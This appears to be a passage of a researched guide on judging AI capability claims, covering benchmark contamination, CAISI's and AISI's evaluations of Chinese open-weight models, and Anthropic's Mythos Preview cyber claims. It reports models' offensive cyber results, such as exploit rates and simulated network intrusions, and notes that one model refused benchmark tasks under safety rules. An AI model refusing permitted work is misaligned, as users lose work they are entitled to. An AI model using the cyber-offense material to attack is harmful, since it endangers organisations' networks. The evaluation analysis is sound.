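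There are innocent explanations for the gap. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said at the announcement that o3 reached 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning it used a lot of computing power on each answer. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* describes 25% as a likely upper bound, from a version that used more computing power than the released model. OpenAI said it had tuned the released o3 for speed. Epoch AI's test setup may also have differed from OpenAI's.

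OpenAI's role in the benchmark gave people a reason to suspect something worse. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 core FrontierMath problems. OpenAI also had access to the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was holding back for independent checks. Epoch AI had not finished that set when OpenAI announced its score. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on the material, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of OpenAI's involvement only after the announcement.

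The secrecy was a serious fault, but the lower score in April is not evidence that o3 had memorised the answers. The difference in computing power explains the gap better. A model needs little computing power to reproduce a memorised answer, so if o3 had memorised the answers, the released version should have reproduced many of them too.

Even the 25% was easy to overrate. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* noted that o3-mini, a smaller model that plausibly scored about as well when it could run code, could not solve any recent problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad. An unreleased OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, though an analyst might have concluded from o3-mini's failure that AI was still far from that standard.

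The 10% score was a better guide to what a customer could do with o3 in April, while the 25% score was a better guide to what OpenAI could do at high cost in December. The expensive result is often more useful for early warning. If the computing needed for a given ability falls fourfold each year, as in the estimate used earlier to judge DeepSeek's costs, a result that costs $1,000 today will cost about $250 in a year.

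### Questions in the training data

The effect of contamination is easy to estimate if the model gets every leaked question right. A model that would score 60% on a test without leaks will score 64% if a tenth of the questions have leaked (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6), and 80% if half have.

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites audits that found overlaps of more than 45% between question-answering benchmarks and training data. It also cites a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed hidden answer options from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, in 57% of cases. These studies concern older models and tests, but the problem remains for any benchmark whose questions are on the internet.

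A developer can also train a model on questions similar to those in the test. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, taking none, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Chatbot Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions from the site, the versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of contests against one of Meta's Llama models. Their MMLU scores did not improve. LMArena objected that an AI judge, not human voters, had decided the ArenaHard contests. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about Arena's own rankings, but it still shows that training on similar questions can greatly improve one score without making a model better in general.

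Keeping the questions private helps, but information about them can still leak slowly through the scores. A developer that tries many versions of a model and keeps whichever changes raise the score will gradually fit the model to questions it has never seen. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest in abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. Keeping questions private also doesn't remove luck, so the best of ten variants will still score too high.

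### What developers disclose in 2026

Readers can now more often see which settings produced a score. Many of Arena's 2026 entries include the effort level, which controls how much work a model does before it answers. Claude Opus 5 appears at both "High" and "Max". Some entries also name the harness, the software the model ran in, which was OpenAI's Codex for one version of GPT-5.4. Developers sometimes also disclose failures, as OpenAI did in October when it said how many mathematical problems its model had attempted.

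Developers and outside evaluators still leave out most of the details an outsider would need to repeat a test. *Evaluation Cards* compared 180 cases in which both had reported a score for the same model and benchmark. The outside evaluators supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic information needed to reproduce the result, and the developers supplied none. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers' reports on chemical and biological tests varied considerably. Many gave some basic information about how testers had tried to get the best performance from a model, but often too little for a reader to tell whether a different approach would have changed the result.

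Published error margins can also be too narrow. Messing notes that OpenAI calculated those in its August 2025 system card for GPT-5 from repeated attempts at the same problems, and warned that they could be "overly tight". The margins showed how much the score would vary if OpenAI ran the same test again, but not if it used different questions.

### Reading one line of a table

Suppose a developer announces that its new model scored 81% on a public test of 500 programming tasks. A table in the announcement lists 79% for the best rival and 65% for the developer's previous model. It omits how many variants the developer tried and which harness the rival used.

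The model leads its rival by two points, or ten tasks. If the developer chose the best of ten similar variants, luck would account for about 1.4 points of that lead. A better-suited harness could easily account for the rest, since the choice of harness typically moved scores by 3.5 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The analyst should report that the two models are about equally good at this test.

The 16-point improvement over the previous model is much harder to explain away. Selection and the harness might together account for about five points. Contamination alone could raise the score from 65% to 81% only if about 46% of the tasks that the old model failed had leaked since it was trained. Intensive practice on similar tasks is a more plausible explanation, so the analyst should look for a comparable improvement on a test that the developer had less reason to prepare for.

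## Retesting a developer's claims with questions it has not seen

Developers are least able to prepare for held-out tests, whose questions they have not seen. An independent evaluator can run these, repeat the developer's own tests to check its figures, and add tests the developer left out. The US government's AI testing centre did all three with a Chinese model in spring 2026. It concluded that the model was about six months further behind the leading American models than its developer's results implied.

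### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released its open-weight model V4 Pro in April 2026. The results in the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), made the model look about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, then tested the model itself and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old (CAISI, 2026).

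CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a public test of difficult science questions, to check that it had set the model up correctly. It did not find that the company's figures were false. Their assessments differed mainly because they chose different tests. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick them by their results.

CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields, and two of the nine were held out. One was PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published. It tests whether a model can rewrite command-line programs in a different programming language. The other was ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. CAISI used a "semi-private" set of these puzzles that a few outside parties may have seen. Because V4's weights were public, CAISI could run the model on cloud computers of its choice without sending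 DeepSeek the questions, which is harder with a closed model.

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
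| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All five | CAISI's overall score | 1,260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

### Placing models and tasks on one scale

CAISI calculated the overall scores with a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The theory treats a student's ability and a question's difficulty as positions on the same scale. Here the models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. The probability that a model solves a task is

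p = σ(θ − δ),

where θ is the model's capability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance. CAISI looked for the values of θ and δ that best fitted the results it had collected, giving each of the five fields equal weight.

The formula is simpler when written in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). When two models try the same task, δ cancels out of the ratio between their odds, so the ratio depends only on the difference in their capabilities. If the formula is right, one number can therefore describe the gap between two models on every task.

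On CAISI's published scale, every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4, so its odds are 3^(460/200), or about 12, times as high. If V4 has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. A later government assessment describes the scale as 400 points for a tenfold increase, which would make the ratio 14, but the difference is probably due to rounding. The gap between V4 and Claude Opus 4.6 is 199 points, or a threefold difference in odds.

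The 12-to-1 ratio does not appear in the table. Apart from one mathematics test on which GPT-5.5 scored 100%, the largest ratio is about 5, on the cyber test. Much of the difference comes from averaging over easy and hard tasks. Suppose V4 has a 90% chance on half of a benchmark's tasks and a 10% chance on the rest, for an average of 50%. With odds 12 times as good, GPT-5.5 would have chances of about 99% and 58%, for an average of 79%. Calculated from the averages alone, its odds would be less than four times as good.

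### Which tests produced the gap

V4 scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond and GPT-5.5 scored 96%, but on PortBench they scored 44% and 78%. GPQA-Diamond has become too easy to show differences between strong models, since even GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap model, scored 87%.

DeepSeek's claim that V4 matched Claude Opus 4.6 holds for some of the tests in the table. V4 beat Opus on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, and was one point behind on GPQA-Diamond. But it was 14 to 17 points behind on the cyber test, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

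DeepSeek's V4 scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a public programming test, and 44% on PortBench, a private one. The gap could mean that DeepSeek trained V4 on the public tests, but the results for GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, make this less likely. It scored 73% on the public test and 41% on the private one. Both developers may have trained their models heavily on tasks like the public ones, but PortBench may also just be harder, and better at separating good models from very good ones.

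The main technical objection to CAISI's result, from Brand and Lambert (2026) in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, is that three benchmarks explain most of the gap. CAISI's weighting supports this objection, because the three tests made up half of V4's result. The cyber test and ARC-AGI-2 each counted for a fifth, since each was the only test in its field, and PortBench counted for a tenth. CAISI also ran only part of the cyber test on V4 and estimated the rest with its formula.

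Brand and Lambert also criticised the simple harness that CAISI used for programming tasks. Developers train their models to work in more elaborate harnesses, such as Claude Code, so a simple one can make any model look weaker than it is. CAISI noted that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'. But it gave every model the same harness and token budget, and nobody has shown that this setup hurt V4 more than GPT-5.5. Brand thinks that open models are closer to closed ones than Lambert does.

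### CAISI's interest in the result

CAISI is not neutral in the competition between the United States and China. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models, and it is the American AI industry's main point of contact in the government. When it published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Outsiders can't inspect PortBench, so they can't tell whether its tasks happen to suit American models.

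An evaluator with such an interest could, without falsifying anything, choose fields in which its own country's companies are strong. Fixing the list of fields in advance would not prevent this. Giving cyberattacks the same weight as the whole of mathematics is a reasonable choice for a security agency, but a university might have weighted them differently.

There are still good reasons to take the result seriously. CAISI published its scores, formula and weights, which allowed Brand and Lambert to criticise them. It also reported findings that favoured DeepSeek. In 2026 it found V4 cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, although in 2025 it had found DeepSeek's best model more expensive than a comparable American one. ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points, belongs to a private foundation, not to CAISI.

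The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested V4 on its own cyber tasks. On short tasks that each needed one skill, V4 was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). In a long simulated attack on a company network, V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months before V4 and was not among the best models for such work. AISI is not fully disinterested, because Britain is an American ally, but this check used different testers and different questions. The results also suggest that V4 was further behind on long tasks than on short ones.

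### Four months or eight?

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into its own index, also using item response theory. By that measure, the best open-weight models have been on average four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Epoch AI has faced questions about its independence because OpenAI commissioned its FrontierMath benchmark, but it has no obvious reason to overrate Chinese models.

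CAISI's eight months is how far one Chinese model lagged behind American ones, while Epoch AI's four months is the average lag of whichever open-weight model was best at the time. The two indexes also use different mixes of tests, and CAISI's gave a lot of weight to V4's weakest subjects.

The way an analyst turns a score into a date can matter as much as the tests. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Among closed models, GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 that November. K2.6 was therefore about five months behind counting from Gemini 3 Pro, the closed model just above it, or about eight and a half counting from GPT-5, the one just below. Epoch AI's margin of error for K2.6 ran from 148.4 to 159.3, a range wider than the average 8-point gap between open and closed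 models.

Those 8 points roughly equal the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. A four-month gap can therefore amount to most of a year of one company's progress if rivals improved faster.

An analyst who needs a single estimate for V4 should probably say "four to eight months" and add that the lower end fits short, familiar tasks and the upper end fits long or unfamiliar ones. DeepSeek's figure of two months is hard to defend as a general estimate.

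### Kimi K3 and the missing cyber tests

Moonshot AI announced a much larger model, Kimi K3, on July 16, 2026, and promised to release its weights by July 27. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company conceded that K3 was weaker overall than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both then less than six weeks old. But of the 35 benchmark results listed in the post, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to a count by scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

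Moonshot's footnotes weaken at least one of those wins. K3 beat Fable 5 by 42 to 35 on SWE Marathon, a test of long programming tasks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card later disclosed that Fable 5 had "hit fallbacks" on 35% of the tasks. A fallback happens when Fable 5 refuses a request under its safety rules and an older Claude model answers instead. Moonshot acknowledged that this might have lowered Fable 5's score.

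The blogger scaling01 also noticed that none of the 35 benchmarks was devoted to cyberattacks, biology or chemistry, and that they included little advanced mathematics. How far K3 lagged also depended heavily on the index used. It was about a month and a half behind on an index that emphasises everyday programming and office tasks, but about five months behind on scaling01's preliminary calculation of Epoch AI's index.

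A week after the launch, AISI and CAISI published a joint test of one of the missing subjects. They used ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which a model has to turn each of 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser into a working attack. K3 scored 32.2%, while leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). UK AISI / CAISI (2026) added that K3 never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, whereas the American models did so on an average of 20 flaws. K3's failure on all 41 is unlikely to be bad luck, because a model with even a 7% chance of success on each flaw would fail on all of them only about 5% of the time.

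The institutes also had K3 attempt a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

This assessment was preliminary, and K3's overall cyber score was based on ExploitBench alone. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The comparison therefore shows what the models can do, but understates how useful K3 was to a criminal compared with the public American versions.

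The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation, training a model on a stronger model's output, might explain why K3 did so much worse on exploits than on standard benchmarks. If so, the weakness might have been a gap in K3's training that Moonshot could fill without building a new model.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro, three months later

On October 23, three months after the joint assessment, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it was K3 with much more post-training. The company reported that it scored 65.7% on the programming test Terminal-Bench 4.0, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (58.2%) and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%). An outside evaluation firm, Artificial Analysis, ranked the three models in the same order on its index, with Opus 5.5 at 58, K3.1 Pro at 55 and GPT-6 Astra at 53 (Willison 2026,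 *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

Moonshot also said that it had cut hacking-related data before releasing the weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. A reader who combined that statement with July's result might have expected a harmless model. In December, however, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro did about as well as an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the details:

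| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small company with basic protections, attacker starts inside | Succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts | Succeeded in 2 of 10 |
| Similar company, better protected, attacker starts outside | Succeeded in 1 of 10 | Succeeded in 0 of 10 |
| Well-secured network with no known weaknesses | Succeeded in 0 of 12 | Succeeded in 0 of 12 |

The results come from too few attempts to rule out a moderate difference in either direction. A model with a true success rate of 50% would still succeed three or fewer times in ten attempts about 17% of the time. The networks had no human defenders, and AISI did not repeat the exploit test on which K3 had done badly. Moonshot's statement about its data may also be true, because removing some training data can make a model worse at hacking than it would otherwise have been and still leave it very good.

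K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack on the second network cost about $42.

### Treating a lag as a delay

The July assessment was right that K3 was well behind, but an official who took it to mean that open-weight models posed little danger to company networks would have been wrong by the autumn. In July, AISI had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, and K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5. The lag had hardly changed, but the best closed models had improved a great deal in the spring, and by the autumn the best open-weight model had made much of the same improvement.

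AISI describes the lag of four to seven months between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. A warning is more useful if it turns that lag into a date. GPT-6 Astra, which was available by October 23, 2026, broke into the well-secured network in every run it completed. Adding the lag to that date suggests that anyone might be able to download a model that can do the same between late February and late May 2027. AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027.

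This calculation assumes that the next lag will be about as long as the last one, which may not be true after a sudden advance. In July, scaling01 estimated that the leaders had been at K3's level about five months earlier, but treated the time Chinese developers would need to reach the leaders' current level as a separate question. On that question, scaling01 estimated that Moonshot would match Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model of the spring, in late December, about eight and a half months after that model's April release. The forecast was about general ability, so the cyber results do not settle whether it was right.

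If open-weight developers take nine months to match GPT-6 Astra, the date moves to late July 2027. A hospital that starts setting up round-the-clock network monitoring in December 2026, and needs nine months to do it, would still finish too late.

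## Judging announcements of dangerous or dramatic capabilities

Outsiders could test Kimi K3.1 Pro on their own simulated networks because Moonshot had published its weights. Such checks are much harder when a developer withholds a model and says it is too dangerous to release. That announcement may also attract customers and investors, even if the warning is sincere.

OpenAI set the precedent in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. The company feared that people would use it for fake news and spam, so it first released only a small version. It released the full model in November 2019, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. People, including a commenter on *Against Credulous AI Hype*, a sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, still cite the episode as a marketing trick. But OpenAI was right that the model wrote fluent text,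 even though the harm was doubtful, so a single verdict on both claims would be wrong about one of them.

### Splitting the claim

An analyst can take such an announcement apart in four steps:

1. Divide it into parts that could be true or false separately.
2. Work out what comparison each part implies: better than what, at which task, and under what conditions?
3. Ask what an older model would have done with the same budget and tools.
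4. Look for outcomes in the world that do not depend on the developer's word.

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 is a good case to practise on. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can use. According to the company, Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available, and instead gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, with up to $100 million of free use. It warned that other developers would soon have similar models and that the consequences could be severe.

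| Part of the claim | Comparison it implies | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is much better at finding flaws | Older models searching the same code on the same budget | Side-by-side searches, judged by the people who maintain the software |
| It is much better at turning flaws into working attacks | Older models given the same flaws | Tests that the best models still often fail |
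| It could seriously harm real organisations | Attacks on networks with working defences | Realistic simulations and actual attacks |
| Others will soon have similar models | The usual lag behind the leading developer | Tests of later models |

The number that made headlines, thousands of flaws, belongs to the first row. Yet Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic had been most concerned about the model's skill at building exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw.

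### Turning flaws into attacks

Anthropic's best-known evidence on exploits came from Firefox 147. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the browser but had turned them into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts (72%) and achieved partial control in another 29.

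*Against Credulous AI Hype* objects that the test setup imitated Firefox without some of its most important defences, and that nearly every success used the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed. When Anthropic removed those two flaws from the test, full successes fell to 4.4%.

Both objections are accurate, and Anthropic had disclosed the facts behind them in the model's system card. Because of the missing defences, the 72% figure does not measure the chance of breaking into an ordinary user's computer. The 181 successes were closer to two successes repeated many times, given the two flaws.

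The gap between the models remains despite both objections, because the older models faced the same weakened browser with the same two flaws and nearly always failed. In the harder version, Mythos Preview still achieved at least partial control in 85.2% of attempts, compared with 7.6% for Opus 4.6, according to *Section 3*, an unofficial transcription of the system card's charts.

The broadest outside check was Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published in June 2026. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. On trend, a model this good would have appeared around November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later in April, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

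The index is not fully independent of the developers, because many of the scores it uses came from their own reports. Anthropic also created one of the four test sets that most raised Mythos Preview's score, though another came from AISI, which has no product to sell. A warning based on this review should quote the interval as well as the seven-month estimate, because a three-month lead would have been unremarkable that April, while a 13-month lead would have left defenders with over a year less to prepare.

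### Two versions and saturated tests

Sceptics also pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many benchmarks. Epoch AI found that some sceptics were comparing GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, while the partners had received a stronger version in April. AISI published its test results for the early version in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and for the later one in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May.

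| Model | Simulated company network | Simulated industrial network |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | Completed 3 of 10 attacks | Completed none |
| Mythos Preview, April version | Completed 6 of 10 | Completed 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Completed 3 of 10 | Completed 0 of 10 |

A sceptic who called the models equal and an enthusiast who called Mythos Preview far better could both cite real results, and each could think the other was ignoring the evidence. The samples were also small. If the April version of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good at attacking the company network, Mythos Preview would still have had at least six of their nine combined successes about 18% of the time. Luck is a less likely explanation because Mythos Preview also completed the industrial network, which no other model had done.

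The other source of confusion was that the models had saturated some tests, scoring at or near the maximum. On Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran, on every attempt. In a separate set of tests by AISI, Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt on the six longest tasks, and GPT-5.5 succeeded in every attempt on five of those six.

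Models that differ greatly in ability can get similar scores on tests this easy. Suppose one model's odds of success are three times another's. If the weaker model solves half the tasks, the stronger one solves 75%. If the weaker model solves 98%, the stronger one solves 99.3%, a difference that would rarely show up in a test of 40 tasks. Sceptics were therefore wrong to infer from similar scores that the models were about equally good. The perfect scores didn't prove a leap either, since a perfect score sets only a lower limit on a model's ability. Two newer and harder benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, later showed large gaps.

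### Finding flaws

The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws is weaker, starting with the count. Anthropic announced that the model had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, but in a technical post the same day, Carlini and colleagues wrote that they could not be certain the flaws were that serious. Anthropic had extrapolated from 198 reports checked by its contractors, who agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Those reports may not have been typical, because Anthropic generally sent contractors the flaws it considered most serious.

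Reports of serious vulnerabilities in real software did rise. Epoch AI counted those published by 21 notable organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. Analysts should look for this kind of outcome, but spending on the search rose at the same time. Anthropic's search of the operating system OpenBSD took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. At that price, the $100 million in credits would pay for at least 5,000 such searches. An older model given that much funding would also have found many flaws.

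Models older than Mythos Preview were already good at finding software vulnerabilities. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported in March that Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. In April, Anthropic advised defenders without access to Mythos Preview to start searching with Opus 4.6.

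Carlini and colleagues describe an internal Anthropic test that comes closest to comparing models on equal terms. Each model got one run at each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes, nearly all minor. Mythos Preview caused 595 minor ones, a little over twice as many, and also took complete control of ten programs, which Opus 4.6 never did. However, giving each model the same number of runs doesn't give them the same budget. If a run with Mythos Preview cost five times as much, Opus 4.6 could have had five tries at each starting point for the same money. The test also mixes finding flaws with exploiting them, so the ten takeovers may reflect skill at exploiting flaws more than skill at finding them.

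The sceptics' favourite case was curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices. Somebody with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent the maintainers a report of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in May that his team had accepted only one, of low severity. He concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that the model found flaws better than earlier tools.

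But those earlier AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 corrections in curl over eight to ten months, so Mythos Preview was searching code with the easier flaws removed. A fair test would have given all the tools the same earlier version of curl, as one of Stenberg's readers suggested. Stenberg also acknowledged that this was only one program and that the model might do better on others. His result is good evidence that the older tools were effective, but weaker evidence of how Mythos Preview compared with them.

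A later scan gives reason for caution about developers' own counts. In November, an Anthropic service that runs on an undisclosed model reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. They had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, so the 11% confirmation rate cannot simply be applied to the thousands of flaws that Anthropic announced in April.

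Another argument came from AISLE, a start-up that sells AI security tools, which reported that even small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. A reply to *Against Credulous AI Hype* objected that AISLE had shown the models selected pieces of code and had not said how often they raised false alarms. Recognising a flaw that someone else has located is much easier than finding it. Suppose a program has 10,000 pieces of code, five of them flawed, and a model flags 90% of the flawed pieces but also 10% of the sound ones. The model would raise about 1,000 false alarms and find four or five real flaws.

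Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that it was unclear how much the model outperformed earlier ones on a fixed budget. Its clearest advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. These advantages could still matter in practice, because people have to check every report.

### Danger to real networks

AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders. Mythos Preview started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results show a danger to small, poorly defended organisations, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

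The absence of attacks using Mythos Preview is weak evidence about how dangerous the model was. Anthropic had given it only to selected defenders, so few attacks were likely whether or not it was very dangerous. Some sceptics argued that no catastrophe had followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5, but that is also weak evidence about Mythos Preview, because GPT-5.5 was worse at building exploits.

The prediction that others would soon catch up has proved more accurate. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos Preview's slightly stronger successor in AISI's tests, came out about six and a half months after Anthropic's warning. "Soon" is too vague to score precisely, but the gap was short enough to matter to anyone who takes a year to replace old software.

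An analyst in June 2026 could therefore have warned a hospital that the time between the discovery of a flaw and a working attack was likely to shrink, and advised it to install security updates faster. The warning would have been sound whether Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws or only hundreds.

### A dispute over credit for an enzyme

An announcement that an AI system made a discovery may also understate how much of the work people did. In the first weeks that Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview, for example, some of them said it had made major research contributions on its own. When the company followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

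In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team. The team had shared that work with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

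The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, reports that Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

Four claims are mixed together here:

- **The enzyme system exists.** Mestre's objection supports this, since another team had reached the same result.
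- **The finding was new.** It was new to the published literature, but apparently not to the Copenhagen team.
- **Claude led the search.** This is the disputed part. Anthropic could help to settle it by publishing the instructions its staff gave the agents and the candidates they discarded.
- **The system is important.** Nobody could say in early October, because its function was still unknown.

Scientists care who was first, but a warning analyst has more reason to care about the third claim. If the agents independently found in 21 hours what a specialist team had found, that would be a notable ability even though they came second. It would be much less notable if people told them where to look. The comparison with an older model also applies here, because the search used about 20,000 agent-hours, and an earlier model or ordinary search software might have found the same system with that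 much effort.

### Why motive alone settles nothing

*Against Credulous AI Hype* suggests that Anthropic may have publicised Mythos Preview to build excitement before selling shares to the public, perhaps because the model was not ready for release. Commenters replied that calling a product dangerous is an odd way to sell it to businesses, and that outsiders would soon expose a false claim. Both sides were guessing at the company's motives, and such guesses cannot show how capable the model was.

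A developer's motive affects how much weight its announcement deserves. Suppose an analyst initially gives a 20% chance that a new model is a major advance, and the developer would announce a danger 90% of the time if it were. If a developer with nothing to gain would raise a false alarm only 5% of the time, its announcement lifts the probability to 82%. If a developer about to sell shares would raise one 45% of the time, its announcement lifts the probability only to 33%. The motive makes the announcement much weaker evidence, but the probability still rises. It would fall only if the developer were less likely to announce a danger when the model was a major advance than when it was not.

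Independent evidence can make up the difference. If an outside test gives a result that is nine times as likely for a major advance as for an ordinary model, the 33% rises to 82%, the same as for the developer with no motive.

A warning is easier to tell from marketing when it comes with evidence that is hard to fake. Anthropic described some software flaws that maintainers had already repaired, so outsiders could examine them. For others, it published cryptographic hashes, which are digital fingerprints of documents it was keeping secret. A hash does not show that a document contains anything of value, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, but it prevents the company from substituting a different one later. Anthropic also promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, so an empty one would have embarrassed it publicly within months.

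Praise from partners is less useful, particularly when they have received free access. The security company Palo Alto Networks said frontier models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks, but it was referring to OpenAI's models as well. Mozilla's assessment was more informative because it included a limit. It rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers but said the model had not found any entirely new kinds of flaw.

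## Estimating the capability of models that have not been released

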